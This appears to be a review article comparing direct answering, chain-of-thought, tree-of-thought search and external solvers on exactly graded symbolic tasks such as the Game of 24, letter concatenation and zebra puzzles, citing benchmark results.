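# Chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting on exact symbolic tasks: when they help and when they fail

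## Direct answers, written steps and tree search

Chain-of-thought (CoT) and tree-of-thought (ToT) prompting are two methods for getting a large language model to work through a problem before answering. A CoT prompt gets the model to write intermediate steps first. In ToT prompting, a separate program has the model propose several possible next steps, rate the resulting partial solutions, and search among them. The names date from 2022 and 2023, when the usual alternative was direct answering, in which the model answers without writing any reasoning first. Researchers often compare these methods on arithmetic puzzles, small abstract machines and games like Tower of Hanoi, because a computer can check the answers exactly.

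### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, y₁ to yₜ₋₁, the model computes a probability p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) for every possible next token (Sharon, 2026, *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*). A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts. The model then runs again with the chosen token added to the text.

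Written steps can matter because of this loop. Once the model has written "13 − 9 = 4", the 4 is part of the input to everything that follows, and the model has run several more times than it would have for a bare answer. Errors also stay in the input, because nothing in the loop deletes a wrong line. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes how later steps usually stay coherent with the mistake and reinforce it.

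The idea of using the output as working memory is slightly older than CoT prompting. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" while adding long numbers or tracing a program's execution.

### One puzzle, several methods

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers and must combine them with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, using each number exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Tree of Thoughts*, the paper that introduced ToT.

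Under direct answering, the model writes only the equation. Once it has written "(10 − 4)", a good part of the solution is settled, so it has to find that part without visible working. With CoT, it writes three short lines that keep track of the numbers left over: 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10), then 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 4, 6), then 4 × 6 = 24.

There are two standard ways to get those lines. In few-shot CoT, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the prompt contains a few example questions, each followed by a chain of steps and an answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution ends with "5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11." The model then follows the same pattern on a new question. Zero-shot CoT needs no examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu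 and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question and called the model twice. The first call produces the reasoning. The second call takes the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and produces the answer.

Putting the steps before the answer matters. When Wei and colleagues moved the chain after the answer, on grade-school word problems with two 2022-era models, accuracy was about the same as with no chain. Accuracy was also close to that baseline when they replaced the steps with a row of dots, which gave the model extra tokens but no content. The second test is limited because the row was only as long as the equation for the problem, and a full chain is usually much longer.

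Self-consistency builds on CoT by sampling many chains for each question, comparing only their final answers, and returning the most common one. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used 40 chains per question and raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on the word-problem benchmark GSM8K.

The vote works when correct chains give the same answer, and Wang and colleagues restrict the method to problems whose answers come from a fixed set. In the Game of 24, different correct equations can split the vote. For example, 4 × (9 + 10 − 13) is also correct. If seven chains produce the earlier solution twice, this one twice, and the same wrong equation three times, the wrong equation wins even though four of the chains are right.

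Best of k would count those same seven chains as a success, because it scores a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attempt that works one time in ten therefore gives a best-of-10 score of about 65%. Yao and colleagues call best of k an oracle setup, since something other than the model has to know which attempt was right. That is a mild assumption in the Game of 24, because anyone can check an equation. Where checking is hard, a high best-of-k score shows only that there are right answers among the attempts. Cai and colleagues stress that more sampling reduces random error but does not correct a systematic error that every chain shares.

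### Searching a tree of partial solutions

Self-consistency and best of k run each chain from start to finish, while ToT intervenes partway through. Its basic unit is a state, which consists of the problem and the steps taken so far. Yao and colleagues describe the method in terms of four design choices.

One choice in tree-of-thought prompting is how to split the work into steps, called "thoughts". In the Game of 24 a thought is one intermediate equation, and in a crossword it is one filled-in word. A thought has to be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and large enough for the model to judge whether it could lead to a solution, which rules out single tokens.

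The program can then generate candidates for the next step by sampling several times independently or by requesting a list in one call. Yao and colleagues preferred the list when steps are short, because the earlier suggestions are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. Sharon warns that lists tend to converge on a few high-probability ideas.

The program also needs a way to rate partial solutions. For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues had the model rate whether each set of leftover numbers could reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and sampled that rating three times. When partial solutions are hard to score individually, as in creative writing, the model can compare several and vote.

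Last is the search order. Breadth-first search extends all the surviving states by one step, keeps the best few, and repeats:

```
TOT_BFS(problem, T, k, b):
    frontier = [problem]              # partial solutions still alive
    repeat T times:
        candidates = []
        for each state in frontier:
            for each step in PROPOSE(state, k):      # model call
                add (state + step) to candidates
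        for each c in candidates:
            score[c] = RATE(c)                       # model call
        frontier = the b candidates with the highest scores
    return ANSWER(highest-scoring state in frontier) # model call
```

Here T is the number of steps, k the number of proposals per state and b the number of states to keep. Take 4, 9, 10, 13 with b = 2, and suppose the model proposes 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 + 9 = 13. The third proposal leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. A good rating eliminates it, whereas a plain chain that began with 4 + 9 could no longer reach the answer. The other two proposals leave 4, 4, 10 and 6, 9, 13. In the next round, 10 − 4 reduces the first set to 4 and 6, and 13 − 9 reduces the second to the same two numbers. Sharon points out that ToT treats different sequences of steps as different states even when they lead to the same situation, so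 without a check for duplicates, one of the two kept states is wasted. The third round multiplies 4 by 6, and a final call writes the equation.

Breadth-first search of this kind cannot recover a state it has dropped, such as 4, 4, 10 if the model wrongly labels it "impossible". Depth-first search follows the most promising branch and backtracks to an earlier state when the rating falls too low. Yao and colleagues used it for 5 × 5 crosswords, where GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct position impossible, possibly because it did not recognise a rare word in the puzzle. Sharon therefore separates the rating, which is a guess about whether a state can lead to a solution, from the goal test, which determines whether a finished answer is right. In the Game of 24, the goal test is ordinary arithmetic.

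ToT takes many model calls. Yao and colleagues kept b = 5 states over T = 3 steps. If every proposal call returned eight steps, one puzzle would need 11 proposal calls and 264 sampled ratings. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) note in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* that even plain CoT uses more computation than direct answering, and that a fair comparison would give both the same amount. This objection is stronger for ToT, because its large lead over CoT with GPT-4 in 2023 came with much more computation.

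Some prompts are called tree-of-thought but use no search program. An instruction such as "consider several approaches, evaluate each one and choose the best" produces a single text, generated left to right. In ToT, as Sharon describes it, a search program holds the frontier and picks which state to expand, while the model is stateless and receives only what each call contains. A practical test is therefore whether the program can discard a branch so that later calls don't include it. A single prompt fails this test because the rejected approaches stay in the text and influence every later token. The text may still resemble a search, with attempts and retreats, and the prompt may well help, but it is a form of zero-shot CoT, so its score is not evidence about tree search.

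### What makes a task symbolic, and its grading exact

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it can be naturally expressed in an agreed formal system such as arithmetic, logic or a planning language. A function f turns the question q into a symbolic expression S = f(q), and a solver can compute the answer from S, as with "12 × 4". Their counterexample asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. This could be expressed in logic, but there is no agreed way to do it. They treat the distinction as a spectrum. Murder mysteries fall somewhere in the middle because motive, means and opportunity follow a rule, but recognising a motive takes common sense.

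The tasks that matter most here, symbolic construction tasks, go further and require a formal object, such as an equation, a list of moves or a machine. Grading is exact in that the object either meets the specification or fails it. Yao and colleagues, for example, accepted an answer only if it was a valid equation that equals 24 and uses each input number exactly once. An exact grader doesn't need to compare text, so both solutions to the puzzle above pass.

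A single small mistake makes an answer wrong under such grading. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. A DFA that accepts exactly the strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's needs only two states, "even" and "odd". Each a switches between them and each b changes nothing. If an answer instead has b lead from "odd" to "even", three of its four transitions are still right, but the machine accepts "ab" and infinitely many other strings that it should reject. Similarly, one illegal move in a move list invalidates the whole plan.

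Long answers are hard to get exactly right even when each move is reliable. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a list of 100 moves is entirely correct about 37% of the time, and a list of 1,000 moves about once in 23,000 tries. Real errors are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. A model can also notice and correct a mistake in its working before giving the final answer, but a mistake in the answer itself makes it wrong.

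Exact grading still depends on finding the answer in the output, which can fail badly. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, one worked example before each GSM8K question. The model scored 3.0% under a simple rule that searched for the example's answer format. Formatting accounts for nearly all of the gap between that score and the 86.9% it reached when they instead prompted it to return only the final number.

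### Answer, intermediate structure and trace

People often call a task "long" or "complex" without saying which of at least three quantities they mean. The first is the length of the answer. The second is the size of the intermediate structure, a formal object such as a table of states that the solution method may have to build, and which can be far larger or smaller than the answer. The third is the length of the trace, the text the model writes before its answer. The state space, the set of all situations that the puzzle, search or machine can be in, underlies the intermediate structure. These quantities can differ greatly in Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one.

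| Task | Answer | Intermediate structure | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | One equation | The numbers left after each operation; a full search covers up to 3,888 sequences of operations | Three short lines, or pages of abandoned attempts |
| Does a string of 1,000 symbols have an even number of a's? | One word | The current state, one of two | Up to 1,000 state updates |
| Tower of Hanoi, ten disks | At least 1,023 moves | The current position, one of 59,049 legal arrangements | A rule in a few sentences, or a rehearsal of every move |

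The string task has a short answer and a small state but tends to elicit a long trace. Ten-disk Hanoi needs a very long answer even if the model has learned a two-line rule that generates it. If scores fall as such puzzles grow, the cause could be the length of the answer, the size of the state or the length of the trace, and the remedies differ.

The trace is also the least reliable of the three as a measure of the work. Cai and colleagues caution that the text written about a problem's state may not accurately reflect the actual state. For example, a model can write a correct list of leftover numbers and then not use it.

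### Reasoning models and hidden steps

In 2022 models usually answered a plain question without writing out steps, so "no CoT" and direct answering meant the same thing. That stopped being true even before reasoning models became common. Pushkin and colleagues tested Mathstral-7B, a 2024 model tuned for mathematics, on GSM8K. It scored 83.8% with the question alone and at most 74.2% with few-shot CoT examples from the dataset. Mathstral writes steps in both cases, so the gap reflects a difference between steps in the model's own style and steps in the style of the examples, not the effect of writing steps. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that sometimes gives its answer before any steps, still improved from 67.3% to 81.4% with "Let's think step by step".

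A reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of thought without being prompted for one. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* says that "think step by step" prompts are unnecessary for the company's o-series models, such as o3, and can sometimes hurt. The reasoning is ordinary generated text. Armin Ronacher, a programmer, illustrated this in August 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which emits a special marker, writes its reasoning, emits another marker and writes the answer. A parser then sends the two parts to separate streams.

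With most commercial models, the user never sees the raw reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide, it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which occupy the context window (the limit on how much text the model can handle at once) and are billed. A request can hit its token limit before any visible text appears. An exact grader would mark that blank response wrong, though the model may have been progressing toward a correct solution.

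A prompt that demands an immediate answer no longer guarantees one. Sprague and colleagues could check their direct condition by measuring how early the answer appeared in the output, but that check cannot detect reasoning in a separate hidden stream. As of late 2026, users cannot switch off reasoning in several leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set reasoning effort to "none". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes thinking, the company's word for this text, as always on. In the company's tests, an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Experimenters could once force an answer by writing the opening words of the model's reply, but this now returns an error. According to Google Cloud's documentation, thinking also cannot be disabled on Gemini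 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of the smaller Gemini 3 models have a "minimal" setting that Google Cloud describes only as close to zero.

A strict direct-answer condition is still possible on some models. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking off by default and Claude Sonnet 5 with an option to disable it. According to the same guide, newer Claude models return thinking blocks with the text left out, so an empty field does not mean that no reasoning took place. Models that adjust their own thinking may also skip it on requests they class as simple, so a condition intended to test CoT can contain no chain of thought.

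The number of reasoning tokens is better evidence, and OpenAI's interface reports it for each response even though it withholds the text. If that count is above zero, the "direct" score already reflects some reasoning, and adding a CoT prompt tests only whether more instructions improve the score. ToT has the same problem, because a reasoning model may produce a hidden chain of thought every time the search program calls it to propose or rate a step.

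## Letter strings, arithmetic and logic: where written steps help

Until about 2024, experimenters could still make most models answer without writing out steps first. The clearest comparisons of direct answering with CoT therefore come from models of that period, and their scores are now out of date. The earliest of these comparisons used two toy tasks that Wei and colleagues devised in 2022.

### Letter strings and coin flips

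In last-letter concatenation, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". In the coin-flip task, a coin starts heads up, a few people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model must determine whether it is still heads up. The few-shot examples used two-word names and two possible flips. Wei and colleagues tested the models on inputs of that length and on longer ones with three or four words or possible flips.

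With PaLM 540B, direct answering got 7.6% of two-word names right and CoT got about 99%. On longer names, direct answering failed, while CoT reached 94.8% on three words and 63.0% on four. Smaller models lost a larger share of their accuracy as names got longer. PaLM 62B fell from about 85% on two words to 59.6% on three and 13.4% on four, and PaLM 8B got about 18% of two-word names right and almost none of the longer ones. Since the examples already contain a perfect template, the model only has to repeat it with new letters or extend it by a step or two.

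The two controls from the word-problem experiments, which replace the steps with a row of dots or put the chain after the answer, give a clearer result here. On two-word names, Google's LaMDA 137B scored 77.5% with CoT, 5.8% with direct answering, 7.2% with the dots and 0.0% with the chain after the answer. On coin flips, it scored 99.6% with CoT and within one percentage point of the 50% expected from guessing in the other three conditions. These tasks need no outside knowledge and very little understanding of language, so the gain almost certainly comes from writing down the letters or flips before the answer.

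The wording of the examples also mattered. When three co-authors each wrote chains for the coin task, LaMDA scored 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4%. In a preliminary test on reversing a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. A low CoT score can therefore be due to the particular prompt.

Kojima and colleagues gave no examples in their prompts. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 0.2% to 57.6% on four-word names and from 12.8% to 91.4% on four coin flips. But 12.8% is far below chance on a yes-or-no question. When they asked for the final answer with the plainer phrase "The answer is", direct answering scored 53.8% on the coin flips and CoT scored 87.8%. More than half of the apparent 79-point gain therefore came from how they requested the answer.

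Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the letter task to lists of up to twelve words. Their CoT examples name each last letter and then join all the letters at once. In least-to-most prompting, the model first splits the list into growing sublists and then solves them in turn, adding one letter to the previous answer each time. For example, "think, machine" gives "ke", and adding "learning" gives "keg". They ran OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on 500 lists of each length, with examples of two and three words:

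| Words in the list | Direct answering | CoT | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

If the risk of error per word stayed constant, a twelve-word list would be as hard as three four-word lists in a row, and CoT would get 0.842³, or about 60%, right. It got about half that. The same estimate for least-to-most prompting is 83%, much closer to the actual 74.0%. Longer lists therefore add steps and make each step less reliable, but the second effect is weaker when each step only appends a letter. With least-to-most prompting, most of the remaining errors came from joining the letters. The model rarely picked a wrong last letter, but it sometimes dropped or repeated one, as when it turned "wsn" plus "s" into "wsnss".

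Written steps can also fail to help on a purely symbolic task. In the SCAN benchmark, a model must turn commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. On the part of SCAN that requires the longest sequences, Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy of 16.7% for direct answering, 16.2% for CoT and 99.7% for least-to-most prompting. The CoT examples showed how to translate commands but had no separate stage for breaking a long command into short ones. In all three conditions, the model could use shorthand such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script expanded into the full sequence.

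### How far the gains extend

In arithmetic, the benefit of CoT depends heavily on how many steps a problem needs. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM 540B got 94.1% of one-operation word problems right both with and without CoT. On MultiArith, whose problems take several operations, CoT raised accuracy from 42.2% to 94.7%. Kojima and colleagues found the same contrast without examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell slightly on the simple problems of AddSub, from 72.2% to 69.6%, but rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith.

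Sprague and colleagues asked whether CoT helps with reasoning in general or mainly with problems of this kind. They first searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answering on the same model and dataset. Those papers contain 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. The average gain from CoT was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, accuracy averaged 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without.

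Some of the exceptions in those other categories turn out to involve calculation. For instance, BIG-bench Navigate counts as spatial reasoning, but solving it comes down to counting steps. A review like this inherits the choices of the papers it covers, including which tasks their authors tested and which results they published. Sprague and colleagues therefore also ran their own experiments, on 20 datasets and 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The averages without examples in the prompt were:

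| Type of task | Direct answering | CoT | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic, including formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning, such as murder mysteries | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The mathematical average understates the effect on ordinary word problems because the category also includes GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which all the models scored close to chance under both prompts. On GSM8K, CoT raised GPT-4o from 58.8% to 95.8% and Llama 3.1 8B from 18.5% to 85.4%. Few-shot prompts helped on largely the same datasets. The wording of the instruction mattered less than the choice of examples had in 2022. On Llama 3.1 8B, four common zero-shot prompts gave similar averages.

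The gains on logic are less certain. On FOLIO, where the model decides whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown, GPT-4o improved from 62.6% to 79.8% with written steps. But the answer parser could not read 12.3% of its direct responses, so formatting may explain much of that gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 74% with or without them. On the easier deductive problems of ContextHub, which also have three possible answers, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.3% to 50.7%. Random guessing would get a third right, so part of that rise only brings a below-chance score up to chance. Mistral 7B fell from 67.3% to 50.3%.

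CoT clearly helped on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, which was puzzling for a test in the knowledge category. Sprague and colleagues sorted the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU. On the rest, direct answering was almost as accurate as CoT. Checking for an equals sign identifies calculation in any subject, including business, where questions often involve working out sums of money. It is less useful for deciding in advance when to use CoT, because the sign may appear only in the response.

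### Planning and execution

To explain why an equals sign matters so much, Sprague and colleagues split a symbolic problem into two stages, planning and execution. In planning, the model extracts the quantities or facts from the question and writes down how they relate. Execution is working out the answer from that specification.

One of their GSM8K problems has Courtney report that there were 48 people, while Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, 48 is 1.2 times the true number, which is 40. A plan in Python could be:

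```
reported = 48
overstatement = 0.20
actual = reported / (1 + overstatement)
```

The experiment compares five settings. For this problem, the model's output in each could look like this:

| Setting | What the model writes | What does the division |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "40" | The model, at once |
| CoT | "48 is 120% of the true number. 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40." | The model, in steps |
| Plan with direct solving | The program, then "40" | The model, at once |
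| Plan with CoT solving | The program, then the value of each line in turn | The model, in steps |
| Plan with an external solver | The program only | Python |

On many datasets and models, writing a plan and then answering immediately did not capture most of CoT's benefit, which suggests that CoT does not help mainly by organising the problem. Accuracy rose strongly only when the model also wrote out the solution steps, either in ordinary CoT or after writing a plan, and the effect was largest in mathematics. In most cases, accuracy was higher still when the plan was given to a solver. The solver was a Python interpreter for GSM8K and GSM8K-Hard, a version with larger numbers, and the automated theorem prover Z3 for the logic datasets. Sprague and colleagues conclude that CoT is a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such solvers.

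GSM8K-Hard also supports this. It replaces numbers in GSM8K problems with much larger ones, so the plan stays nearly the same but the arithmetic gets harder. GPT-4o's accuracy with CoT fell from 95.8% on GSM8K to 60.3% on GSM8K-Hard. GPT-4o may also have seen the original problems in training, which could explain some of the drop.

Two details of the design weaken the comparison. The external-solver setting used different prompts from the two settings in which the model solved its own plan, so its plans may have been better. Also, a program is already a set of written steps, so "plan with direct solving" tests whether a plan alone is enough, not how well a model can formulate a problem without writing anything.

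Older results suggest that written steps also once helped models more with planning. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had LaMDA 137B write only an equation before its answer. It scored 5.4% on GSM8K, slightly below the 6.5% it scored when answering directly, while full CoT reached 14.3%. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. With only an equation, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, mistakenly taking 25% of the minutes instead of 25% of the points, and answered 6. With sentences, it calculated 5 points for the second period and 9 in total.

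Wei and colleagues also passed the equations in the chains to a calculator, which corrects the arithmetic but not the reasoning. This raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so most of its remaining errors were not arithmetic. On the easier MAWPS problems, a calculator raised LaMDA's score from 57.9% to 69.3%. The 2022 and 2024 findings are consistent if CoT helps with whichever stage a model finds difficult. By 2024, models could usually formulate a grade-school problem correctly and had more difficulty executing the solution.

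### When a solver does better

A solver can only execute what the model gives it. If the model writes 48 × (1 − 0.20) for Courtney's problem, Python returns 38.4 whether or not that expression is correct. Whether a solver helps should therefore depend on how hard the problem is to translate compared with how hard it is to work out.

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested this on five datasets. They motivate the study with the long traces of reasoning models, but the models they ran, GPT-4o and CodeLlama-13B, are not reasoning models. In the solver conditions, the model wrote Python or Prolog, a logic programming language. GPT-4o's results were:

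| Task | CoT | Best solver result |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.7% |
| GSM-Reversed (the answer is given and an input is missing) | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| GSM-Hard (very large numbers) | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| EntailmentBank (deriving a conclusion from stated facts) | 81.8% | 27.4% |
| ZebraLogic, hard puzzles | 8.9% | 62.1% |

The first row goes against the general pattern reported by Sprague and colleagues. Little of the arithmetic in GSM8K is hard for GPT-4o, and turning the story into code can lose rules that the wording only implies. The result reverses when the numbers are large. Translation is most difficult for EntailmentBank. He and Wang cite a sentence saying that the air holds less carbon dioxide after plants absorb some of it. A language model can reason from that sentence directly, but a Prolog program needs an explicit rule for it.

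In zebra puzzles, by contrast, the clues are easy to translate but the search is hard. Each puzzle describes a row of houses, each with its own owner, colour, pet and so on, and gives clues that leave exactly one arrangement. "The red and yellow houses are next to each other" becomes a condition that their positions differ by one. With H houses and F features, each feature has H! possible orders, so there are (H!)^F arrangements in all. (He and Wang print H! × F, which is far too small.) A constraint solver tries a value, follows the consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. He and Wang observed that language models tend to use rule-based deduction rather than trial and error, and often drew conclusions that did not follow from the clues.

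Accuracy fell with puzzle size as follows. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores come from the benchmark's published results:

| Houses × features | Possible arrangements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CoT | GPT-4o with Python | GPT-4o with Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 216 | 62.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 331,776 | 10.0% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| 5 × 5 | about 25 billion | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
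| 6 × 6 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |

With the solver, accuracy still collapses, but on larger puzzles. The Prolog scores drop straight from 72.5% to zero, which looks more like a search that became too large to finish than a gradual build-up of translation errors. Larger puzzles do carry more risk of such errors, since they have more clues and one mistranslated clue can ruin the answer.

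Much of the benefit also depended on how the model wrote the code. By default, GPT-4o tended to write imperative code, which spells out a procedure, and it often did some of the deduction itself and skipped steps. He and Wang therefore showed it one example in a declarative style, where each sentence of the puzzle becomes one condition and the solver does all the inference. This raised the Python score on hard puzzles from 26.5% to 62.1%. With the same kind of example, CodeLlama-13B reached 20.0%, more than twice GPT-4o's CoT score, although CodeLlama got only 22.1% on GSM8K when reasoning in text.

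The solver conditions had one advantage over CoT. If the code produced a syntax error, the model received the error message and could try again, up to ten attempts in all. These retries raised GPT-4o's zero-shot Prolog score on GSM-Hard from 49% to 71%. They hardly affected the Zebra results, so they don't explain the large gap on those puzzles.

### Short answers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns tasks with short answers. Of the 20 datasets that Sprague and colleagues ran, twelve are multiple choice, three ask for a verdict such as true or false, and four ask for a short answer such as a number. The last accepts free-form text, but another language model grades it, so the grading isn't exact. Their experiments also included almost no long-horizon planning. The largest answers in this section are SCAN's action sequences, which a script helped to write out, and a Zebra grid with at most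 36 entries.

When the answer is short, the model can carry out the steps in its trace and correct a slip before answering, but when the answer is a long list of moves, the steps are themselves the answer. A solver can also carry out the steps in the model's place. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method called LLM+P, in which the language model translates a task into a formal planning language and a conventional planner finds the plan. A success then shows that the model can state the problem correctly, but not that it could have written out the moves itself.

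## Game of 24: what tree search added

On grade-school word problems, models of 2024 usually set up the right calculations but made mistakes carrying them out. In the Game of 24, by contrast, the arithmetic is trivial, and a player fails by combining the wrong numbers. Yao and colleagues wanted tasks where early decisions matter, and the main result of their 2023 paper is that GPT-4 solved 4% of these puzzles with CoT and 74% with ToT. Later experiments tested how much of that gain came from searching well and how much from the extra computation.

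### A tree of 3,888 paths

Each step replaces two numbers with the result of one operation. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows six operations, because order matters for subtraction and division but not for addition and multiplication. That makes 36 possible first steps. The three remaining numbers allow 18 second steps and the last two allow 6, so the full tree has 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 paths. A short program can try them all in a fraction of a second. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives 48 and 24 options for the first two steps, which is the count if 4 + 9 and 9 + 4 are different steps.

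For 4, 9, 10 and 13, only nine of the 3,888 complete paths reach 24. Only seven of the 36 first steps leave numbers that can still make 24, so a first step picked at random loses the game about four times in five. Four of the seven are 13 − 9, 10 − 4, 9 + 10 and 13 − 10. The other three are the same subtractions in reverse order, which give negative numbers. Any first step that combines 4 with 9, or 4 with 13, makes 24 unreachable.

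### Three rounds on 4, 9, 10, 13

The search program of Yao and colleagues begins by asking GPT-4 for possible next steps. Suppose the model proposes these eight:

| Proposed step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: 4 × (10 − 4) |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes: 4 × (19 − 13) |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes: 4 × (9 − 3) |
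| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | No |
| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No |

The program doesn't have access to the last column, so it scores each state by adding up three ratings from GPT-4. Sharon gives 2, 1 and 0 as example values for "sure", "maybe" and "impossible", so a state rated "sure", "sure" and "maybe" would score 5. The rating prompt relies on a quick look ahead, such as finding that 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, and on a sense of size, such as recognizing that 1, 2 and 3 are too small. Neither helps much with 10, 13 and 13, so "maybe" is a likely rating for that state even though the correct one is "impossible".

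The program keeps the best five states. Only four of these eight are alive, so even with perfect ratings it would carry one dead state forward, which only wastes some computation. The search fails only if it drops every live state. In the second round, all four live states can lead to the same pair, 4 and 6, which the model can easily rate "sure" because the third round only has to multiply them.

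The model does some of the solving when it rates the remaining numbers. To justify rating 4, 4 and 10 "sure", it has to find 4 × (10 − 4), which solves the puzzle. Each rating call is therefore a short chain of thought about an easier puzzle with fewer numbers.

### GPT-4's scores in May 2023

Yao and colleagues took their puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 of them by how long people need to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on numbers 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard. The results are now history, but most later work starts from them:

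| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 7.3% |
| CoT | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency with 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answering, then up to ten rounds of correction | 27% |
| Direct answering, best of 100 | 33% |
| CoT, best of 100 | 49% |
| ToT, keeping one state | 45% |
| ToT, keeping five states | 74% |

In the correction condition, the program told GPT-4 whenever its equation was wrong.

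CoT did slightly worse than direct answering, which is unusual for an arithmetic task. About 60% of the CoT attempts had already failed after the first step, such as "4 + 9". The CoT prompt contained five solved puzzles, each with exactly three intermediate equations and no false starts. A model that follows this pattern and begins with 4 + 9 = 13 has to continue from 10, 13 and 13 to an answer, because the examples include no backtracking. Since this baseline left no room for a second try, the result doesn't show that written reasoning in general is unsuited to the puzzle.

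Sampling many chains per puzzle helped less than the average success rate suggests. If each chain had the same 4% chance on every puzzle, 100 chains would solve about 98% of the puzzles, but they actually solved 49%. GPT-4 must have had a much better chance on some puzzles and a very small chance on about half of them, where sampling more chains mostly didn't help.

ToT with one state kept follows a single path, like CoT, but chooses each step from several candidates after rating them. It scored 45%, so more than half of the total gain came from comparing options before committing to one. Keeping five states added another 29 points. In a replication by Wang, Jain and colleagues (*Reasoning in Token Economies*, 2024), ToT scored 65% with one state, 77% with three and 74% with five, which suggests that keeping more than three adds little.

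Search adds much less when the right next step is easy to recognise. In *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined 50 GSM8K word problems and found that 49 can be solved by a simple rule, which is to repeatedly find an equation with only one unknown and solve it. Following this rule never leads to a dead end, and self-consistency beat ToT on GSM8K when both had the same token budget. Yao and colleagues also found only a small gain on 100 GSM8K questions, from 86% with CoT to 90% with a simple form of ToT.

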